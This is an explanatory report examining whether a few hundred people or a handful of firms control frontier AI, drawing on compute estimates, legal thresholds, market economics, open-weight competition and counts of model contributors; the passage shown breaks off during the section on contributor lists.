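# Do a Few Hundred Actors Decide the Future of AI? The Evidence on Who Builds, Influences and Should Shape Frontier AI

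## The claim and the three things it can mean

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are the most capable of their time or close to it. They write prose and computer code, answer questions and carry out increasingly long tasks. Most people know them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training one takes a great deal of money and tens of thousands of specialised chips, so few organisations attempt it. Many people, including the head of one frontier AI company, infer from this that a few hundred people, or a handful of firms, decide how AI turns out for everybody. That inference conflates a fact about who builds the models, a causal claim about how far the builders control what follows, and a judgement about whom to persuade or who ought to decide.

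### What the speakers counted

The "few hundred" figure comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (June 2024). He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, had situational awareness, meaning that they expected, as he did, models that would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He was counting people who, in his view, understood what was coming. A few lines later he called the same people "the ones building this technology", but the two groups can differ, since an investor who follows the forecast may be unable to train a model, and some engineers who train models may not believe it. His figure applies to mid-2024, because he was describing the situation "right now" and expected the world to wake up before long.

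Stephen Pimentel's article in The Blaze, *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. Pimentel's evidence is mostly about hiring. Companies offer seven-figure salaries to lure researchers from rivals, and 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the paper on Meta's first LLaMA model had left the company by 2025. This is decent evidence that developers think these people are hard to replace, but it shows very little about who decides what a model is for, who may use it or whether to release it. Yet the headline moves straight from the ability to build models to control of the Earth's future.

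Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google known for criticising social media, put the number of decision-makers at six. In *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), the Singju Post's transcript of his interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, dated 27 November 2025, he objected that "six people make that decision on behalf of 8 billion people" without anyone's consent. The decision was to press ahead with AI at some risk of killing everyone. Harris did not name the six, and his evidence was second-hand. He had heard that a co-founder of one leading company, asked to suppose a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of utopia, said he would accelerate. By February 2026 the claim had become broader. In the wording that Steven Boykey Sidley quoted in the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, six people are "determining the future",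 and the top lab leaders in general believe in those odds and accept the bet, whereas in the interview Harris had reported only one co-founder's answer to a hypothetical question.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the people such remarks are about. In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025), he told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. On an Indian podcast in February 2026, Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" in who had come to lead such fast-growing companies, and that power had concentrated "almost overnight,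 almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

At the opening of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against letting "a handful of countries" or "a few billionaires" decide where AI goes (Guterres, 2026, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He was saying how things ought to be, and he offered remedies, including a scientific panel of 40 experts and a proposed $3 billion fund for computing power, skills and data in developing countries. Sidley replied in the Daily Maverick that what Guterres warned against is exactly what is happening. That may be right, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

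These figures measure different things, so they can all be correct. Six chief executives could direct a couple of hundred specialists, while hundreds of people elsewhere understand the work but have no authority over it. Rao's number doesn't support Harris's complaint because it counts something else.

### How a frontier model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers need hardware from other companies to set these numbers. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and specialised manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Data centre owners install the chips in large clusters and provide power and cooling. The largest owners, often called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some developers own their clusters and others rent them. "Compute" usually means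 the chips and chip time used to train and run models.

The developer's own work starts with data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers and data workers collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. Pre-training comes next and uses a large amount of compute. The model predicts what follows a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. Repeating this over trillions of fragments of text gives the model most of its general knowledge and skill.

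Later training turns the predictor into something people can use. People write or label examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model further on them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage, developers determine much of the model's behaviour, including what it will refuse to do. Some of these methods require a lot of human labour, so the people who make a model include many data workers who are not included in any count of powerful actors.

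After testing, the developer decides how to release the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it change, restrict or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download it, run it and train it further, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. Monitoring and updates continue after release, and other companies build products on the model.

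Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used for training, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If each chip runs at 40% of that rate during training, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

That total has legal force in California. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places duties on "frontier developers". In the National Law Review's summary, the term covers any person that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others can build) with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500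 million in the previous calendar year. A fixed total is easy to check, but it doesn't measure capability. As chips get cheaper, developers well behind the best will cross it, while an efficient developer may come close to the best without reaching it. California's Department of Technology therefore has to review the definitions every year. In ordinary use, a frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself rather than adapting or using models trained elsewhere.

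The distinction matters for counting because different developers sometimes carry out different stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A firm that trains an open-weight model further makes choices about how that model behaves without having paid for pre-training. Developers are the main decision-makers at several steps, but at others they are customers of chip makers and data-centre owners, who act before a developer can begin, as do the governments that regulate them. The same report describes pre-training as particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources and data.

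### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the popular claim goes like this:

1. Few actors build frontier models.
2. The actors who build frontier models determine how AI turns out.
3. So those actors are the ones who matter, either (a) as the people to persuade or (b) as the people entitled to decide.

Harris, Guterres and Amodei all reject the last clause. They assume or fear that a few people decide the future of AI, and they object to that. The persuasion reading is the practical one. It appeals to anyone with limited time who wants to change the course of AI, because if six or six hundred people control it, they are the people to talk to.

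Harris uses the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for another purpose, but it also shows that a few companies can make a product without deciding its future. CFCs were gases used in refrigerators, hairsprays and deodorants. A fairly small group of chemical companies, the largest of them DuPont, made most of the world's supply. Scientists found that the gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Governments then agreed on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which by Harris's count 195 countries have joined, and made the companies within their borders phase the gases out. The makers kept some influence because the phase-out depended on replacements that they had to develop and sell, but that influence fell well short of determining the outcome.

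Suppose instead that no government had acted and the companies' production plans alone had determined how thin the ozone layer became. The companies would have controlled the outcome without having any right to decide it. The resulting cancers would have affected people all over the world, and skill in making refrigerants gives nobody the right to impose them. It also would not follow that campaigners should have focused on persuading the companies. A company that was persuaded to stop would have lost its customers to competitors. The actual treaty restricted companies and their competitors whether or not anyone had persuaded them.

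Steven Bartlett, who was interviewing Harris, replied by citing global warming, where decades of warnings conflicted with strong economic incentives and countries did not change course. This is a fair objection to any hope that AI will follow the ozone case. It does not refute the logical point, because the ozone example only has to show that one can accept an earlier step and consistently deny the next.

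### What would count against each premise

The premise that few actors build frontier models would be false if thirty independent organisations could each train a model within a few months of the best. One warning sign would be newcomers matching the leaders with far fewer resources. Pimentel describes how DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the best American systems with about a tenth of the computing power. It would take a steady supply of such entrants, not just one, to refute the premise. A looser cut-off for what counts as frontier always yields more builders, so anyone who defends or attacks the premise has to fix the cut-off before counting.

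One can test whether builders determine what happens by looking for cases in which they didn't get what they wanted, such as a law that changed what a company released or a chip shortage that halted a training run. An article in Townhall, a conservative American site, defends the industry by arguing that the market punishes developers for bad risks and the government regulates the effects of their products. If this is accurate, builders have less control than their critics suppose. How well these checks work is an empirical question, and the article gives no example of a developer that changed course because of either one.

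Harris's own account provides another kind of evidence against control. He describes company heads who believe that if they hold back, somebody worse will get there first, so competition pushes everyone towards shortcuts. Any one of them can certainly add to the risk. But if a rival would produce much the same model a few months later, his decision to stop changes little, and "six people are deciding" overstates what any one of the six can do. All six together might be able to stop, but the phrase implies that they decide jointly, when Harris describes them as competitors.

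The case for persuading insiders would weaken if insiders who were convinced of the danger went on as before. Harris gives the example of Elon Musk, who warned for about ten years, by Harris's account, that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and supposedly used a meeting with President Obama to press for regulation. Harris says that once ChatGPT had set off a commercial race, Musk decided he had no choice but to join it. This is only one example, told by a critic, but it isn't obvious that more persuasion about the danger would have changed the result. Evidence that legislators, courts or customers had moved companies further than private argument had would also weaken the case.

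Entitlement differs from the other meanings because no count can establish or refute it. Some facts are still relevant: who would suffer if things went wrong, whether builders judge the risks better than others do, and whether any other body could make the decisions competently. Harris and Sidley base their case on the lack of consent from the people affected. The Townhall article replies that a vote can provide legitimacy without competence. By the same reasoning, a developer's competence does not make its decisions legitimate.

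### The charge of flattery

Critics soon noted that the "few hundred" claim in Aschenbrenner's essay suited Aschenbrenner himself. The pseudonymous writer IridiumEagle, in *Situational Blindness*, objected that the opening makes the reader an "initiate to secrets only the elect few have reckoned with". Fortune (2025) noted that Aschenbrenner had, "not surprisingly", included himself among the few. He had also just founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, so he stood to profit from a reputation for seeing further than the market.

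In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Leicht, an early critic of Aschenbrenner's essay, doubted the sequence of events it predicted, partly because he thought market incentives for such progress were too weak and a decisive government response was implausible. But he accepted that the essay represented the beliefs of a larger group of important people in AI. The essay is therefore useful evidence of what insiders thought in 2024. It is poor evidence of how many people understood AI, because it treated agreement with Aschenbrenner's forecast as the test of understanding and so excluded anyone who had studied the same trends and come to doubt them.

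The essay's purpose also fits poorly with the idea that only insiders matter. According to Fortune, Aschenbrenner meant it as an equivalent of the "Long Telegram", the cable in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to rouse Washington to the Soviet threat, and he wanted governments and investors to act. There would have been little point in writing to them if the few hundred already controlled the outcome.

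## How many organisations train frontier models

By public estimates, about a dozen organisations have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, and only two have passed 10^26. Four had a model within 5 points of the best score on one capability index in May 2026, and at least seven had one within 10 points. All these counts are well below the thirty independent developers that would refute the claim that few actors build frontier models. But they don't all include the same companies, because a developer can pass one threshold easily and miss another.

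### Counting by training compute

The most detailed count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. By mid-2025 it had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, they searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They looked more closely at any model that scored as well as the weakest models above the threshold.

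Most developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch had to estimate it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so Epoch could estimate the total if a developer disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For example, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In other cases Epoch worked from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from a stated cost.

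When developers disclosed too little for other methods, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate compute for the rest. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch had no numerical estimate for some models on the list, such as OpenAI's o1, but included them because of their performance and the chips their developers had. It could not say confidently whether another 22 models exceeded the threshold.

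The 33 models came from only 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the American start-up Inflection had two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. If the cut-off were twice as high, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco and Inflection would drop out. At a cut-off of 10^26, only xAI and Anthropic would remain, and Anthropic's place is doubtful because Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

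Epoch AI's May 2026 data add Alibaba, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for training Qwen3-Max. Inflection has lost most of its staff to Microsoft. The total for late 2026 is therefore still about twelve developers, although the number of models has grown.

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cut-off of 10^25 FLOP is a fiftieth of that, but a cut-off set relative to the largest run would keep pace. If a frontier developer is one with a model that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, the cut-off is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and five developers meet it on Epoch's estimates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta only just qualify. Google's qualifying model is from 2023, because Epoch had too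 little information to estimate the compute of its later ones, and Meta's was still in training when Epoch made its estimate.

### Rank, capability and the law

The same five companies rank highest by total compute, which includes compute for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a company's mix of chips. It often has to infer these amounts from electricity capacity or spending, and it is especially unsure about Google DeepMind and Meta.

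A top-five ranking lists five organisations no matter how many train frontier models, so it helps to count them only if there is a large gap below fifth place. There is some evidence of such a gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But Epoch's ranking does not yet cover Chinese companies in detail, and Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger than MiniMax and Zhipu.

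Capability is closer to what people usually mean by "frontier". The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 5 points of it. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, was 8 points behind, and Alibaba and Z.ai were 9 behind. These scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, so a cutoff that includes developers 5 points behind but excludes one 8 points behind is partly arbitrary.

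Legal definitions also rely mostly on compute. The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives several reasons why the legal count will differ from a simple count of large models. The Act does not cover models offered only outside the EU, such as in China. It may exempt models already on the market before August 2025, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. But it may cover companies that modify another company's model.

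California's threshold is ten times higher, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies above a certain revenue. Most companies that can pay for such a training run will exceed that revenue, so the revenue test mainly exempts well-funded start-ups with little revenue yet.

The table's training figures are all Epoch's estimates. A dagger marks those Epoch calls speculative or preliminary, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column is an inference. OpenAI, Google and Meta appear there under California's law because one more year of growth at the usual rate would have taken them past 10^26, although no published estimate puts them above it.

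| Developer | Country | Largest estimated training run (FLOP) | Fixed cut-off passed | Top five by compute | Points behind the best score, May 2026 | Legal threshold probably met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 6.6 × 10^25 † (GPT-5) | 10^25 | yes | 0 | EU, California |
| Google DeepMind | US | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 10^25 | yes | 3 | EU, California |
| Anthropic | US | 1.5 × 10^26 † (Claude Opus 4) | 10^26 | yes | 3 | EU, California |
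| Meta | US | 5.2 × 10^25 † (Llama 4 Behemoth) | 10^25 | yes | 4 | EU, California |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | US | 5.0 × 10^26 † (Grok 4) | 10^26 | yes | 12 (Grok 4, July 2025) | EU, California |
| Nvidia | US | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4) | 10^25 | no | – | EU possible |
| Alibaba | China | 1.5 × 10^25 † (Qwen3-Max) | 10^25 | no | 9 | EU possible |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | 10^25 | no | 9 | EU possible |
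| ByteDance | China | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | 10^25 | no | – | EU possible |
| Huawei | China | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | 10^25 | no | – | EU possible |
| Moonshot | China | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | neither | no | 8 | neither |
| DeepSeek | China | 4.2 × 10^24 (V3.2) | neither | no | 13 (V3.2, December 2025) | neither |
| Mistral | France | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | 10^25 | no | – | EU possible |
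| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | 10^25 | no | – | EU possible |

The mismatch between training compute and capability is largest for Moonshot and xAI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier. On Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Even if the speculative figure for Grok 4 is several times too high, a law based only on training compute would cover xAI and miss a developer whose model performs as well. Mistral is the only European company that clears any of these cut-offs, with a 2024 model that used about twice the EU's threshold for training compute.

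### Many more models, not necessarily more developers

A few organisations can produce many models above these thresholds. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. These ranges are 90% intervals, and the totals are cumulative, so a model released in 2023 still counts in 2028.

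They first projected the total compute used for AI. Past data on training suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while another analyst's projection of chip supply and use suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

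Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large together received about ten times as much compute, so around 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning let the largest single run take a random share of the year's total, between 5% and 50%, and drew models from each size range until the compute ran out. They repeated the whole process 1,000 times and counted how many models exceeded each threshold.

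Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which weakens this as a test. The 2024 result is a better test because they left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value. Their data also leave out models that attracted little notice, so the true totals may be higher.

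Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead started by projecting the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and spread them over sizes below the largest, following the pattern since 2010. Its median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 was 24, close to Epoch's 30, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts rely on Epoch's database.

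Much of this growth occurs because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep getting larger. Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. In Epoch's median scenario, the total above 10^26 reaches 235 in 2030, but only 11 models are within a factor of ten of that year's largest run. In its pessimistic scenario, only three are, and they come from one or two developers.

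Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch lists as future work. The median forecast, a rise from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, requires 132 new models in three and a half years. If the twelve developers on Epoch's list released all of them, each would release about three a year, slightly fewer than OpenAI did between GPT-4 in March 2023 and mid-2025. The forecast could therefore come true with no new developers or with dozens. Kumar and Manning expected more companies at the top and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals, but Inflection had stopped being a serious contender a year before their paper appeared.

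### Why there are few

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra attribute the small number of frontier developers to the costs of the business. They identify a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer the model produces. A developer pays for pre-training once, however many customers it has. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of output costs $1. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2, while one that sells ten billion has an average cost of $1.10 and can undercut the smaller one. This is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday or find errors in code, so one training run serves many markets.

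The fixed cost has also risen very fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Much of that pays for serving customers, but a new company that wanted to match Anthropic's research would have to raise a substantial part of the total before it had any customers.

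How many frontier developers can survive depends on whether revenue keeps up with costs. If the industry earns $60 billion a year after the cost of running its models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, at most six can cover their costs. If those earnings then double while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, at most four can. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

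They worried most about tipping, in which a market with many competitors ends up with one or a few. Many online platform markets tipped in the 2000s. Companies lost money for years in the hope of winning the market, until most gave up and the survivors charged monopoly prices. Economies of scale contributed, as did network effects, which make a service more useful as more people use it. Platforms also improved by learning from their users' data, and users who had settled on one were reluctant to switch.

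AI models share some of these features, since training is expensive and users have habits. Network effects are much weaker, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when somebody else signs up. User data helps improve models, but most of the improvement comes from other sources. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from user data can even benefit lagging firms, if each additional batch of data adds less than the one before.

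They add one force towards monopoly that platforms did not have. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best model may build the next one faster and pull further ahead each time. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, they argue, this might produce a lasting monopoly, provided that further progress did not become harder too quickly.

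### Why there is more than one

The market has not tipped towards monopoly so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had a model that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's best model was 50 points ahead of Meta's, in fifth place, which under the leaderboard's Elo scoring means it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. It would win about 68% against the original GPT-4, so many of the 14 had passed an old model but were still some way behind the leaders.

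Leads at the top have also been short. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's capability index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If better models were helping their owners pull further ahead of competitors, leads should have grown longer. This evidence covers only released models, and a company could have a larger lead with a model it has not released.

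Competition on price was fierce too. In Joseph Bertrand's textbook model, two companies that sell the same product keep undercutting each other until the price just covers the cost of one more unit. Korinek and Vipra thought that the leading developers were close to this point in 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months. Such prices benefit customers but leave nothing to pay for training. Fierce competition therefore drives out developers that cannot find money elsewhere, which helps to explain why there are few. Several can still survive for a while if they have rich owners or patient investors. Meta, for example, could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising.

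In 2024, several start-ups stopped competing to build frontier models without formally closing. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising training costs were an important factor in all three deals.

Something similar seems to have happened in China. In *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles*, Osawa described the difficulties of six start-ups nicknamed the "six little dragons": MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, Stepfun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Epoch AI's study of job postings at six of the most notable Chinese AI companies included only MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu from this group, alongside DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. The other three start-ups may still train models, but they have become less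 prominent.

### New entrants and the open-weight lag

xAI is the clearest example of a company that bought its way in. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was third on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum". That is a demanding condition, and nobody outside the group has met it since. The five developers at the top of their list in September 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, the same five that Epoch considers to have the most compute two years later.

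More recent challengers have come from China and have had much less compute, and most of them release open-weight models. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about used to be almost all Meta's, but over the previous year had all been Chinese. He added that every four to six months, a new one restarts the discussion about whether open models are closer than ever to the best closed ones.

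In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones to take at least another six months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 is a more serious challenge than DeepSeek's R1 was in January 2025, because nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

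How far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap from January to May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the capability index. It also finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The leading score rises in jumps, so a lag in months depends heavily on when the last jump came, and four months may understate the gap.

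Tests of particular skills give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A developer can therefore be at the frontier for everyday coding but half a year behind in the skills that worry governments most. The cyber measurement falls at the lower end of the range Amodei gave in May, when he said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios had treated Kimi K3's release as refuting him, but Kimi K3's results were on general benchmarks.

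In a comparison that includes models from December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top of its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. One possible reason Chinese developers have not taken the lead is that some methods of catching up require someone else to have already built a stronger model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves a great deal of compute. Epoch AI discusses distillation and skilled staff as ways in which developers with little compute might keep up. A count of companies near the frontier therefore includes any that depend on distillation and could not push the frontier forward alone.

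The challengers do put pressure on the leaders' income. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Fortune reported that American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies have begun to use Chinese models. If a rival offers similar performance within half a year at a much lower price, the leader has only that long to charge a premium for a model that was expensive to train. So far the challengers have earned little. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so most of the money for larger training runs will have to come from investors or, at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, from other parts of the business.

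## How many people can build a frontier model

Estimates of how many people can build a frontier model run from a few dozen to a thousand. They are opinions, mostly from people who hire AI researchers, and none is based on a published count. Contributor lists and staff figures suggest that the five developers with the most compute employ between a few hundred and a few thousand people who shape training runs. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how much someone must contribute to count.

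### Where the popular numbers come from

The "couple hundred" figure that The Blaze turned into a claim about the Earth's future comes from a remark about hiring. Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at Databricks, a data-software company, was telling the Wall Street Journal how hard some jobs were to fill. According to the Journal's wording, which OODA Loop reprinted, he meant candidates who had trained large language models from scratch, or who could help solve hard problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Sloan (2024) repeated the figure that April in Fortune's *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’*.

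In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer suggested the figure of 1,000, asking Rao whether fewer researchers than that can build a new frontier model, and he answered "Yeah." His answer is compatible with a couple of hundred, but it leaves out many people the work requires. Rao said that scaling up a model also takes "infrastructure talent", the people who build the software and cloud systems it runs on, and he thought that pool was growing. In his view, only the top researchers remained scarce, and finding one was "like looking for LeBron James".

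Rao had a stake in whether talent seemed scarce. Databricks had bought his previous company for $1.3 billion in 2023, and he defended the very high prices that larger companies were paying for start-ups with talented staff. People who have sold such a start-up benefit when buyers believe that talent is scarce. But he also helped recruit top researchers for Databricks, and a recruiter gains nothing by telling candidates how rare they are. He was not promoting the technology either, since he told The Verge that artificial general intelligence was not close and that models had more or less stopped improving. His view was probably sincere, but it was an impression from the job market.

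Later estimates have the same weakness. In May 2025, eight sources told Reuters that the elite group numbered anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand, according to the Gulf Times version of the story. Reuters said the estimate rested on a belief that a very small number of researchers had made unusually large contributions to language models and could determine whether a new one succeeded or failed. Fortune (2025) attributed an estimate of fewer than 1,000 research scientists to several industry insiders. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026), published by Euronews, said that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale, but gave no source.

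These figures barely changed between 2024 and 2026, although developers hired heavily and released many more large models. A real count would probably have changed, so it seems more likely that insiders and journalists were repeating a number that sounded right.

### What the contributor lists show

Developers often credit their staff by name in a model's technical report. Although these lists show who worked on the model, and the popular estimates are about who could have, readers can count the names.

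*DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) lists 270 people under research and engineering and another 48 under business and compliance. One Chinese company, whose previous model was well behind the best, therefore credits more researchers and engineers than the couple of hundred people Rao thought might be qualified worldwide. Many of the 270 may have had narrow jobs, such as making one piece of software run faster on a particular chip. Rao would not have counted all of them, but the report does not identify a core group.

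Some other developers do name contributors to their models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) names 76 core contributors to Google's open-weight model, which is not its flagship. The phone maker Xiaomi credits 57 in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and thanks several internal teams without naming their members. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names 28 core contributors and 59 others for a Z.ai model that works with images as well as text. For comparison, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists everyone who worked on a South Korean model that has government support and is not at the frontier.

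| Model | Core contributors | Other people credited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | no separate group | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 76 | a longer separate list |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 57 | internal teams, members not named |
| GLM-5V-Turbo (Z.ai) | 28 | 59 |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | no separate group | 18 in model engineering, 20 in data, 2 in computing infrastructure, 3 in business |

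Five core groups of 28 to 76 people each would total a few hundred, but each developer decides for itself who counts as core. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) puts everyone who worked on Google's flagship model in a single list of contributors that doesn't give their roles. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin appears in it alongside the engineers.

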